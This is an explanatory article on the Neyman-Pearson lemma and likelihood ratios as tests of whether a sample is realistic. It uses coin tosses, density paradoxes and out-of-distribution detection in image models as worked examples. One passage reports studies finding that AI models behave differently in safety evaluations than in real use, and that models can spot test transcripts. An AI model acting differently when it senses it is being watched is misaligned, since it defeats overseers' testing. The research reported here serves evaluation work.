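# The Neyman-Pearson Lemma and Likelihood Ratios as a Test of Whether a Sample Is Realistic

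## What does it mean to ask whether a sample is realistic?

The Neyman-Pearson lemma is a statistical theorem about choosing between two explanations of the same data. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved it in their 1933 paper, *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. When each explanation assigns a definite probability to every possible outcome, the best test uses the ratio of the two probabilities for the observed data, called the likelihood ratio. Machine-learning researchers have since used this ratio to judge whether an image, a text or a recording is realistic.

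"Realistic" has no agreed formal definition. The definition that best fits the lemma comes from the position paper *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024). A sample x is realistic if it is a plausible draw from a distribution P, where P describes how the real data come about. A distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to 1. Whether a sample is realistic therefore depends on the source distribution P. For example, an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is realistic if P is the distribution of MNIST digits but unrealistic if P is the distribution of natural photographs.

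This definition leaves out human perception and accuracy, which people often have in mind when they call a sample realistic. Theis asks how an idealised observer would judge, and only hopes that people, who face a similar task, will mostly agree. On accuracy, Hamdi and Gündüz (2026), in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination*, point out that a decoder could ignore the compressed file and return a good picture picked at random from a fixed database. Its output would be perfectly realistic but useless for recovering the original picture.

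The answer also depends on what counts as one sample. A generator that always returns the same excellent photograph passes if an observer sees one output but fails if the observer sees ten. Much of compression theory compares whole distributions, and Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025) object in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* that such a definition doesn't let us ask whether an individual picture is realistic. In Theis's definition, x can be either a single picture or a batch of them.

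### Who needs a measure of realism

Anomaly detection is the oldest use for a measure of realism. A neural network gives unreliable answers on data unlike its training data, so its operators want a warning when such data arrive. Forgery detection is the same kind of problem, with P as the distribution of photographs that cameras take. People who build image generators need the measure to grade their output, and *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson) still describes automated grading as a challenging problem. For generated text, P would be the distribution of human writing.

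In compression, the engineer wants a function, which researchers call a critic, that scores how unrealistic each sample is. A computer then searches for the output with the best combination of small file size, closeness to the original and low score. Theis notes that such a search will run into any weakness in the critic. The critic therefore has to account for every flaw the search might find, whereas a detector only has to catch a limited set.

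The question of realism has recently come up in AI safety testing. Developers put a model into simulated situations to see whether it misbehaves, and the results mean little if the model behaves differently in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it compared succeeded less often in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. One way to check a scenario is to show a model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used the model under test as the judge. When that model was Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, it judged the ordinary test transcript more realistic in only 10% of pairings. The figure would be about 50% if the judge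 could not tell the two apart.

The choice of P also needs care. Ten of the 30 real transcripts in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) contain misbehaviour. If none had contained any, a judge could have picked out the tests just by looking for misbehaviour.

### Twenty tosses

A coin is easier to think about than a transcript, because P is known exactly. Suppose someone hands over this record of 20 tosses:

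HTHHTHTTHTHHTHTHTTHT

Did a fair coin produce this record of 20 tosses, or did a person make it up? The record has 10 heads and 10 tails. The result switches between heads and tails in 15 of the 19 pairs of neighbouring tosses, and no run of the same face is longer than two.

Psychologists' main finding about invented coin tosses is that people switch between heads and tails too often. Falk and Konold (1997), in *Making Sense of Randomness*, measure this with the alternation rate, the number of switches divided by the number of neighbouring pairs. For the record above it is 15/19, or 0.79. A fair coin averages 0.5, and the invented sequences in the studies that Falk and Konold collected averaged between 0.56 and 0.61. People also balance heads and tails too closely. *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* reports that invented strings of ten tosses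 contain exactly five heads more often than chance would produce.

So the even split and the many switches are both some evidence that a person produced the record. But 15 switches is a lot even for a person. Someone who switched 60% of the time would average 11.4 switches, and the coin would average 9.5.

In a similar real case from 1962, Alberoni showed people a supposedly random sequence of 49 symbols with an alternation rate of 0.81, and they all judged it random. A fair coin alternates that often in fewer than one sequence in 100,000. Falk and Konold suspect that Alberoni made the sequence up.

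### The vocabulary of a test

There are 1,048,576 possible strings of 20 tosses, too many to list, so the terms are easier to learn on strings of three. Let P be the fair coin, which gives each of the eight strings probability 1/8, or 0.125. Let Q be an inventor who starts with heads or tails equally often and after that switches 60% of the time. The inventor writes HTH with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18, and we calculate the probabilities of the other strings the same way.

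| Strings | Switches | Probability of each under P | Probability of each under Q | Q/P | Logarithm of Q/P (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTH, THT | 2 | 0.125 | 0.18 | 1.44 | 0.53 |
| HHT, HTT, THH, TTH | 1 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| HHH, TTT | 0 | 0.125 | 0.08 | 0.64 | −0.64 |

The null hypothesis is that x was drawn from P, which here means that a fair coin made the string. The alternative is that x was drawn from Q. A test is a rule, fixed in advance, that lists the strings on which to reject the null hypothesis. Suppose the rule is to reject on HTH and THT.

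Any such rule can make two kinds of error. It can reject a string that the coin made, which statisticians call an error of the first kind, or a false positive. The coin produces HTH or THT a quarter of the time, so this rule's false positive rate, also known as its size, is 25%. The rule can also accept an invented string, which is an error of the second kind. The inventor writes HTH or THT 36% of the time, so the rule makes this error on the other 64% of invented strings. The test's power is the share of samples from Q that it rejects, which here is 36%.

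A rule that rejects HHH and TTT instead also has a size of 25%, but its power is only 16%. The first rule catches the inventor more than twice as often with the same false positive rate, so there is no reason to use the second against this Q. A test is most powerful if no other test with an equal or lower false positive rate has greater power, and the lemma identifies such a test.

Neyman and Pearson left the choice of size to the investigator. They compared it to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be enough to convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict the innocent or to acquit the guilty depends on the punishment and on the danger that released criminals pose, and mathematics can only show how to control the two risks.

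The likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) is the probability of the sample under the rival account divided by its probability under the source. For HTH it is 0.18/0.125 = 1.44, so the inventor writes HTH 1.44 times as often as the coin produces it. A large ratio is evidence that the sample is unrealistic, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that it is realistic.

Researchers often take the logarithm of the ratio, because ratios from independent samples multiply and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If HTH comes up in two separate records, the combined ratio is 1.44 × 1.44, or about 2.07, and the combined logarithm is 0.526 + 0.526, or about 1.05. A logarithm of zero means the sample is equally likely under both distributions.

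Sources differ on which probability goes in the numerator. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar content in images, puts the rival there. Psychologists who study judgements of randomness tend to put the fair coin there, so that a high score means "more random". *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) uses both conventions. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning data from some source other than P.) From here on, the ratio is always Q(x)/P(x).

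When a quantity varies continuously, as height and the brightness of a pixel do, the probability of any exact value is zero. For example, the probability that a person is exactly 172 cm tall, to infinitely many decimal places, is zero. Statisticians therefore use density, which is probability per unit. If the heights in a group are spread evenly from 150 to 200 cm, the density is 0.02 per centimetre, or 2 per metre. A density can thus exceed 1, and its value depends on the units. The units cancel in the ratio Q(x)/P(x).

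### Rare, unlike the others, or from somewhere else

People who ask whether a sample is realistic may have any of three different questions in mind, and the answers can come apart.

The question "Is x rare under P?" does not help with the 20 tosses if taken literally, because every record of that length has the same chance under a fair coin, one in 1,048,576. The question becomes meaningful only after someone picks a feature to count. Ten heads is the most common number of heads in 20 tosses and comes up 17.6% of the time. Fifteen or more switches between heads and tails come up 1% of the time, and records with no run longer than two come up about 2% of the time. The same record is ordinary or rare depending on the feature counted. People do count different features, and *A Consideration of Alternative Sample Spaces Used in Coin-Toss Problems* describes these three as possible grounds for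 judging a string of tosses. Even a sample that is rare on a sensible count may be genuine, since P sometimes produces rare samples.

Whether x looks like other draws from P is a question about resemblance, and the answer again depends on the features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many detectors in machine learning measure resemblance when their users want to know about origin. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used its internal features to detect pictures of dogs. Training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

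People can also misjudge whether a sample looks random. Falk and Konold cite an experiment by Lisanby and Lockhead in which people called human-made strings random significantly more often than strings from a random source. A person who thinks the 20 tosses "look like a coin" may be responding to the same switches between heads and tails that a statistician would count as evidence against a fair coin.

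The definition of realism leads us to ask whether x came from P or from something else. Neyman and Pearson began with this question in *On the Use and Interpretation of Certain Test Criteria* (1928), five years before the lemma, when they set out to decide whether a given sample had been randomly drawn from a given population. They observed that the problem exists only if the investigator is prepared to consider other populations. Even if a sample is very rare under P, they wrote, that does not justify rejecting P if no more probable hypothesis is conceivable.

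A fair coin gives HHHHHHHH and HTHTTHTT with the same probability, 1/256, yet only the run of heads makes anyone suspicious. In *Subjective randomness as statistical inference*, Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues explain the suspicion as an inference about where the string came from. People suspect the eight heads because some regular process would produce them far more often than a fair coin would, while few such processes would produce the other string. The paper also warns against confusing a random process with a random-looking outcome, since a fair coin does sometimes land heads eight times in a row. Theis makes a similar point in terms of probability. Whether a sample x is realistic depends on how probable the distribution P is given x, but many measures of realism use the probability of x given P.

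Suppose 500 students each toss a fair coin 20 times and write down the results. About five of the records will have 15 or more switches between heads and tails. Those records are unusual by that count, but they are all genuine. A student who has heard that fakers avoid long runs could instead invent a record with a run of five heads and nine switches in total, and it would look ordinary.

To compare the two accounts of the record that starts HTHH, we first have to specify how a person would have invented it. One way is to assume a 60% switching rate, but that rate is an average over people who differ a good deal, and a minority repeat the same face too often.

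## Why is a high probability under the model not enough?

Calling a sample realistic if it has a high probability under the source distribution P, and unrealistic if it has a low one, fails even for coin tosses. The rule is convenient because it uses only P, which saves us the effort of working out how people invent coin tosses. It is also common. Theis notes that unsupervised anomaly detection generally defines an anomaly as a point with low probability or density under a distribution of normal examples.

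### Coins

Every record of 20 fair tosses has the same probability, 2⁻²⁰, so the rule cannot rank the record that starts HTHH above 20 heads.

The problem is worse for a slightly biased coin, such as one that lands heads 51% of the time. Its most probable record of 20 flips is 20 heads, with a probability of about 1.4 in a million, which is 1.49 times the probability of any particular record with ten heads and ten tails. Yet anyone who saw 20 heads from this coin would suspect a fault. The coin usually gives about ten heads because 184,756 different records have exactly ten heads and only one has 20. Theis imagines a program that simulates such a coin but, because of a bug, outputs only heads. Checking the probability of the output would never reveal the bug.

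Counting heads would expose a record of 20 heads, which comes up only about once in 700,000 records. But the alternating record HTHTHT... has exactly ten heads, so it would pass. We could add a test for the number of switches between heads and tails, then one for the longest run. Each new test catches another kind of fake, but also rejects some more genuine records.

Theis takes this further with a feature that checks whether the record is exactly HTHT...HT. A fair coin almost never produces that record, so a test that rejects it has a tiny false positive rate. But the same is true of every other record, so if we ran one such test for each, we would reject whatever the coin produced. We therefore have to choose which features to test, and the fair coin's probabilities don't help us choose.

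### Density depends on the coordinates

Another problem is that rewriting a continuous quantity can change which values have the higher density, although a change of units doesn't, since it rescales every density alike. Theis's example is an exponential distribution with rate 1, whose density at x is e⁻ˣ, so values near zero look best. Suppose we record y = e⁻ˣ instead, which loses no information because y can be converted back to x. To convert the density, we multiply it by the absolute rate at which x changes with y, which is 1/y, or eˣ. The result is e⁻ˣ × eˣ = 1 for every value, so no value looks better than any other. If we record z = e⁻²ˣ, the original order reverses, and larger values of x look better.

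| Quantity recorded | Density, written in terms of x | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | e⁻ˣ | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| y = e⁻ˣ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z = e⁻²ˣ | eˣ/2 | 0.55 | 10.0 |

The chance that x falls between 0.1 and 0.2 is the same in all three rows, and only the density changes. Le Lan and Dinh conclude in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) that density-based detection can fail even with a perfect model of P and even in low dimensions. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath point out a limit to this objection in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021). No change of coordinates can raise a density of exactly zero, so samples that P could never produce stay at the bottom of the ranking.

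### A narrow distribution inside a wide one

Zhang and Wischik give an example in which the coordinates are fixed and the model of P is exact, but samples from another distribution, Q, still tend to have higher density under P than samples from P itself. P is the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Q is a much narrower normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.01.

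The natural logarithm of P's density at x is −0.919 − x²/2, so its average over many samples depends only on the average of x². That average is 1 for samples from P and 0.01 for samples from Q, which gives an average log density of −1.419 for P's samples and −0.924 for Q's. If we draw one sample from each distribution, the one from Q has the higher density under P about 94% of the time, so a detector that flags low density would do far worse than chance here.

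*FLatS* (Lin and Gu, 2023) uses the same pair of distributions to compare the values 0 and 1. The value 0 has a higher density under P, but it is much more suspicious because the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) is 10 at 0 and about 3 × 10⁻²¹ at 1.

A standard normal distribution in one dimension often produces values near 0, where its density is highest, but in many dimensions it almost never produces a sample near its point of highest density. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If these are independent standard normal values, the density is highest where they are all zero. A sample's squared distance from that point is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so its distance is close to √3,072, or about 55. This distance typically varies by less than 1 between samples, so nearly all of them lie in a thin shell.

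A high density is not enough because probability is density times volume. Halfway in from the shell to the centre, the density is higher by a factor of about 10⁵⁰⁰, but the volume is smaller by a factor of 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, so the inner region gets almost none of the probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* with a normal distribution over images whose centre is a plain grey picture. The grey picture has the highest density, but samples from the distribution almost never look like it.

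### House numbers and CIFAR-10

This became a practical concern for machine learning in 2018. Since at least 1994, researchers had proposed pairing a classifier with a model of its training data, so that the system would decline to answer when an input had low density under that model. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on modern image models.

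Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow, which turns random noise into an image through reversible steps. We can run these steps backwards to calculate the exact density of any image. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood (here, the density under the trained model) of CIFAR-10 photographs held back from training and of images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View. They repeated the experiment with FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes) in place of CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits) in place of SVHN.

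The likelihood was reported in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

The model gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than the kind of photographs it was trained on. The gap was 1.075 bits per dimension, which adds up to about 3,300 bits per image over 3,072 dimensions.

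Several easy explanations for the reversal fail. The whole distribution of SVHN scores was higher, so a few odd images had not skewed the average. Two other kinds of model, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, showed the same reversal. Averaging five separately trained Glows made almost no difference, and the gap was present throughout training. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The reversal occurred in only one direction, as a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 model never generated anything that looked like a house number.

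### Competing explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as in the narrow-normal example. The two collections have roughly the same average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them, with variances of 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in the three colour channels, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. When the team pulled the pixels towards mid-grey, the likelihood of both collections rose, as expected from this explanation. Their derivation is approximate, though, and covers only a simplified version of Glow.

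Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, put the point more generally. The entropy of a distribution is the average negative log-probability of its own samples, so a varied distribution has a high entropy. When samples come from Q, their average log-likelihood under a model is

−(divergence of Q from the model) − (entropy of Q).

The divergence, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is how much lower the average log-probability of Q's samples is under the model than under Q itself. In the narrow-normal example the divergence is 1.808 and the entropy of Q is −0.884 (entropies of continuous quantities can be negative), which gives an average log-probability of −0.924, as before. For P's own samples the divergence is zero and the entropy is 1.419, which gives −1.419. The divergence lowers the average for the foreign samples, but their low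 entropy more than makes up for it. On this account, even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 could assign higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropies of the image collections, which is hard in high dimensions, but relied on CIFAR-10 being visibly more complex than SVHN. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the entropy account by adding random noise to the SVHN images, which raises their entropy. They scored detection by the chance that the detector ranks a random foreign image as more suspect than a random genuine one. Guessing gives a score of 50%, but in the original CIFAR-10 and SVHN setting the score falls below 10%. It rose steadily as the noise grew, reaching nearly 100% once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.01. This fits the entropy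 account, but noise probably also makes the images fit the model worse, so the experiment doesn't isolate entropy as the cause.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blame the models instead. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many draws. If so, the true density of a house number is zero, and a model that gives it a high density is wrong. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) had made a similar argument, using an example in which the best-fitting bell curve peaks at 0, a value that is highly unusual in the data.

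Zhang and colleagues use arithmetic to show how a model that generates good pictures can still give foreign images higher probability than genuine ones. Suppose P spreads its probability evenly over a million images, and the foreign collection has 10,000 images that P never produces. A model moves 1% of the probability from the genuine images to the foreign ones. Each foreign image now has a probability of one in a million, and each genuine image has 1% less. Yet 99% of what the model generates is genuine, and its average log-likelihood on genuine images has dropped by only about 0.01, from −13.8155 to −13.8256. With 100 foreign images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the drop is about 0.0001, which ordinary measures of model quality would hardly register.

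They also have some experimental support. They trained a PixelCNN++ to assign lower density to foreign images, and its likelihoods on genuine images stayed high. So these networks can represent a better solution, but ordinary training doesn't find it. They also cite an experiment in which removing Glow's convolutional layers, which look for local patterns, improved its detection of foreign images even though its likelihoods got worse.

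Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede part of this. If the two collections did not overlap, a perfect model would give house numbers an average log-likelihood of minus infinity, and no trained model does so. But Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody can test whether the collections overlap. Both accounts are probably partly right about CIFAR-10. The narrow-normal example is more important for judging realism in general, because it involves no fitting error.

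The question is still open in 2026. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) describes the reversal as widely replicated and lists another possible cause, that likelihoods mostly reflect low-level features common to many image collections. The effect does not seem to be universal, though, judging by the title of another 2026 paper, *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*

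### The typical set

If genuine samples rarely fall near the point of highest density, perhaps we should ask whether a sample's probability is close to what is usual for genuine samples. The asymptotic equipartition property, a result from information theory, makes this idea of a usual probability precise.

Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time. The probability of a record of tosses is the product of the probabilities of each toss, so its negative log-probability is a sum. Each head adds 0.415 bits and each tail adds 2 bits. By the law of large numbers, the average per toss approaches its expected value as the record grows, which is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits, the entropy of one toss.

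The typical set consists of the records whose average negative log probability per toss is within a small margin of the entropy. With a margin of 0.1 bits, it contains the records with about 69% to 81% heads. A genuine record of 100 tosses falls in the set about 87% of the time, and one of 1,000 tosses more than 99.99% of the time. The record with nothing but heads averages 0.415 bits, so it falls outside the set even though it is the most probable record. For the normal distribution over images, the typical set is the thin shell.

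Nalisnick and colleagues turned this into a test in their 2019 paper. They compare the average negative log-likelihood of a batch of images with the average for the training images, and reject the batch if the difference in either direction is too large. They set the threshold by resampling real images held back from training.

With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of pairs of SVHN images and every batch of ten, with a false positive rate of about 1%. But it failed when images from another dataset had likelihoods similar to those of the training images. For a Glow model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images peaked at nearly the same value as those of faces. The average likelihood of the CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than the average for new faces was, so any threshold that rejected the CIFAR-10 images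 would also have rejected faces.

Typicality is close to a necessary condition for realism, because long genuine records almost always meet it. But the boundary of the typical set is partly arbitrary. For long records from the 75% coin, Zhang and colleagues replace one ordinary member of the typical set with the all-heads record. The new set is the same size and slightly more probable, since all heads is more probable than any single record with 75% heads. The new set is therefore at least as good by the standard of being small and almost certain to contain a genuine record, yet a test that used it would accept a record from a coin stuck on heads.

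Typicality is far from sufficient to show that a sample is realistic. Every toss of a fair coin adds exactly 1 bit, so the average per toss always equals the entropy and the typical set contains every record, including 20 heads in a row. Theis's other example is an image whose pixels are independent normal values, so that genuine samples look like static. The density depends only on the image's distance from the centre of the distribution, so a computer can make a photograph typical by changing only its contrast. The photograph then passes the test even though it is still recognisable as a photograph.

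Zhang and colleagues construct a similar case with two independent standard normal values, x₁ and x₂. They flip the sign of x₂ whenever the two values have opposite signs. The new points never have coordinates with opposite signs, while half of the genuine points do. But each point stays the same distance from the centre, so its density under the model doesn't change. Any test that uses only the density, including a typicality test, therefore rejects the new points exactly as often as genuine ones.

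The typical set can also be very large. Theis notes that its size can exceed 2 to the power of the record's total entropy by a factor of up to 2 for each extra bit of margin. For 1,000 tosses and a margin of 0.1 bits per toss, that factor can reach 2¹⁰⁰. This does little harm in data compression, where it adds only a tenth of a bit per toss, but when judging realism, it means that unrealistic records in the set can vastly outnumber realistic ones.

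The test's success on house numbers does not settle the dispute over causes either. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), Wang and colleagues built a more general version of the test and found that it worked well. They concluded that the earlier failures did not clearly show that the models were badly fitted. Zhang and colleagues reply that if a model wrongly gives some images too high a likelihood, those images will also lie far from the average, so the test would catch them whichever account is right.

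Bomatter and colleagues trained newer flow models and found that typicality and a related method still had undesirable biases. Their own method runs the flow backwards to turn an image into noise, then checks whether the values follow a bell curve and whether neighbouring values are unrelated, as they would be for a genuine image. These are again chosen features, and the researchers acknowledge that no single test can detect every form of dependence. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes the repairs more broadly, including those that use likelihood ratios, for relying on one or a few summary numbers.

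### When low density is a fair sign

Zhang and Wischik think it entirely reasonable to use low density to decide whether a point is an outlier, meaning a point far from where P usually puts its samples. Suppose P is the standard normal distribution and a measurement is 6. P produces values that far from zero about twice in a billion draws, so a rule that rejects them will almost never reject a genuine sample from P. Most of the alternatives we would consider, such as a faulty instrument or a copying error, would produce a 6 far more often than P does.

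Low density works as a warning when the rival spreads its samples more widely than P does. Testing for it in effect compares P with a completely flat alternative. The image experiments fit this pattern. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow model on house numbers, which are simpler images than the photographs in CIFAR-10, the photographs did not get a higher likelihood than the house numbers, and the typicality test rejected 98% of pairs of photographs.

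A measurement of 6 can favour P, however, if the only other possible source is the narrow normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The measurement is 60 standard deviations from the centre of that distribution, whose density at 6 is smaller than P's by a factor of about 10⁷⁷³. P is therefore by far the better explanation, even though 6 is a very unusual measurement for P.

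## What does the Neyman-Pearson lemma prove?

Whether a measurement of 6 is suspicious depends on the alternative, and the lemma gives the best test against a given alternative. It applies when the source distribution P and the alternative Q are both fully specified, so that each assigns a definite probability or density to every possible sample. Neyman and Pearson called such hypotheses simple.

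A likelihood ratio test rejects the null hypothesis P whenever Q(x)/P(x) is at least some fixed number c. The Neyman-Pearson lemma proves that no test with the same or a lower false positive rate has greater power against Q. If a sample is possible under Q but impossible under P, the ratio is infinite and the test always rejects P.

### The proof

For a fair coin the lemma is almost obvious. All 1,048,576 records of 20 tosses are equally likely, so a test with a false positive rate of 1% can reject about 10,000 of them. To catch as many invented records as possible, we should reject the 10,000 that the inventor writes most often. When P is not uniform, rejecting some samples adds more to the false positive rate than rejecting others, so we should reject those with the highest ratio of probability under Q to probability under P.

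The 1933 paper proves this by comparing two sets of samples. Let R be the set that the ratio test rejects, so that Q(x) ≥ c × P(x) inside R and Q(x) < c × P(x) outside it. Let R′ be the set that some other test of the same size rejects. Samples that are in both R and R′ add equally to the power of both tests, so we can leave them out. Let A be the rest of R and B be the rest of R′.

1. The tests have the same size, so P(A) = P(B).
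2. All of A lies inside R, so Q(A) ≥ c × P(A).
3. All of B lies outside R, so Q(B) ≤ c × P(B).
4. Therefore Q(A) ≥ c × P(A) = c × P(B) ≥ Q(B).

Adding back the shared samples gives Q(R) ≥ Q(R′), so the ratio test has at least as much power. If the other test has a smaller size, P(B) is smaller than P(A) and this inequality still holds.

### Counting switches

We can now build the best test for the 20 tosses, once we have chosen Q. Suppose the inventor from the three-toss example now switches 70% of the time instead of 60%, which keeps the numbers clear. A record with s switches has probability ½ × 0.7ˢ × 0.3¹⁹⁻ˢ under Q and ½ × 0.5¹⁹ under P, so the ratio is

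Q(x)/P(x) = 1.4ˢ × 0.6¹⁹⁻ˢ.

The ratio depends on the record only through s, the number of switches, and each extra switch multiplies it by 7/3. The best test therefore counts switches and rejects records that have too many. This follows from our choice of Q, so we didn't have to guess which feature to count.

The record that starts HTHH has 15 switches, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 20. A test that rejects at 15 or more switches has a size of 0.96% and a power of 28%, so it misses 72% of invented records even though it is the most powerful test of its size.

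A test that uses only the number of heads does much worse. Suppose we reject records with four or fewer heads or 16 or more. This test has a size of 1.2% but catches only about 0.02% of the inventions, because someone who keeps switching rarely strays far from an even split. Rejecting balanced records works better, because the inventor writes exactly ten heads 26.8% of the time, while the coin produces ten heads 17.6% of the time. If we reject about one in 18 of the records with ten heads, chosen at random, the size is 0.96% and we catch 1.5% of the inventions. No test of that size based on the number of heads alone catches more.

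*A Partial-Matching Proof of the Neyman–Pearson Lemma* (Tabri, 2026) gives the general reason for this, which is that no processing of a sample can raise the greatest power available at a given size. Counting heads discards the order of the tosses, which contains most of the evidence against this inventor. Counting switches also discards most of the record, but we can still calculate the likelihood ratio from what remains, so the test loses no power.

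### The threshold is an exchange rate

A lower cutoff catches more inventions and rejects more genuine records.

| Reject at | Size | Power | Ratio at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or more switches | 0.96% | 28% | 20.2 |
| 14 or more | 3.2% | 47% | 8.6 |
| 13 or more | 8.4% | 67% | 3.7 |
| 12 or more | 18% | 82% | 1.6 |
| 11 or more | 32% | 92% | 0.68 |

Moving the cutoff from 15 to 14 adds 2.2 percentage points to the size and 19.2 to the power. The gain of 8.6 points of power per point of size is exactly the likelihood ratio of a record with 14 switches. Moving the cutoff from 14 to 13 adds another 19.2 points to the power, but it adds 5.2 points to the size.

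The blog post *The Shadow Price of Power* (2009) uses this trade to explain the lemma in economic terms. Adding a sample x to the rejected set has a benefit of Q(x) and a cost of c × P(x), where c is the price we put on false positives. The sample is worth adding if the benefit exceeds the cost, that is, if Q(x)/P(x) is greater than c.

The same reasoning explains why we use the ratio of the probabilities rather than the difference. Suppose we count only the switches and reject records with exactly 14, the number for which Q exceeds P by the most. This test has a size of 2.2% and a power of 19%. A ratio test of the same size has a power of 39%. It rejects all records with 15 or more switches, which give more power for each false positive, and just enough of those with 14 to bring its size to 2.2%.

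The lemma doesn't tell us which c to choose. MIT's *Deciding Between Two Simple Hypotheses* (2015), a set of lecture notes, derives c from the costs of the errors and from how likely each hypothesis was before the test. To minimise the expected cost, we reject when the ratio exceeds

(probability of P × cost of a false positive) / (probability of Q × cost of a miss).

Suppose a teacher thinks that one record in ten is invented, and that a false accusation is twice as bad as missing an invented one. The threshold is then (0.9 × 2)/(0.1 × 1) = 18. The teacher should reject at 15 switches, where the ratio is 20.2, but not at 14, where it is 8.6. If the two hypotheses are equally likely and the errors equally bad, the threshold is 1 and the cutoff drops to 12 switches.

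### Reaching a size that no cutoff gives

No cutoff in the table has a size of exactly 5%. The sizes jump from 3.2% to 8.4% because the number of switches must be a whole number. A test can still reach a size of 5% if it rejects all records with 14 or more switches and a random 35% of those with exactly 13. That test's power is 54%.

With this kind of randomisation, the lemma provides a most powerful test for every size between 0 and 1. The test needs to randomise only when a sample's likelihood ratio exactly equals the threshold. Rejecting any of these samples adds the same power per false positive, so it doesn't matter which of them the test rejects.

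Tabri's proof makes this freedom easy to see. It multiplies P by c and, at each sample, removes the amount that c × P and Q have in common. The test must reject the samples where some of Q is left and accept those where some of c × P is left. Where the two are equal, nothing is left and the test can do either. In Tabri's example, three outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under P and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 under Q. The best test of size 35% always rejects the third outcome and rejects the second outcome half of the time, which gives a power of 0.5 + 0.15 = 65%.

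*The Shadow Price of Power* calls the cases in which randomisation helps "boring, merely-technical complications". In practice, a teacher wouldn't accuse a student by lottery, and would probably settle for a size of 3.2%. With continuous data, exact ties usually have zero probability, so randomisation isn't needed.

### The ratio is the same in any coordinates

Rewriting an exponential variable x as y = e⁻ˣ or z = e⁻²ˣ changed which values had the higher density, but it doesn't change the likelihood ratio. The factor that converts the density, called the Jacobian, depends on the point and the change of coordinates but not on the distribution, so it multiplies the densities of P and Q equally and cancels in the ratio.

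For example, let P be the exponential distribution with rate 1, as before, and let Q be the exponential distribution with rate 2, whose density at x is 2e⁻²ˣ. The table gives both densities at x = 3.

| Quantity recorded | Density under P | Density under Q | Q/P |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.050 | 0.0050 | 0.10 |
| y = e⁻ˣ | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| z = e⁻²ˣ | 10.0 | 1 | 0.10 |

P's density at this point varies by a factor of about 200 across the rows, but the ratio is always 2e⁻³, or about 0.10. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* proposes that an invertible change of coordinates should not alter the result of any anomaly detection method. The ratio therefore meets this requirement.

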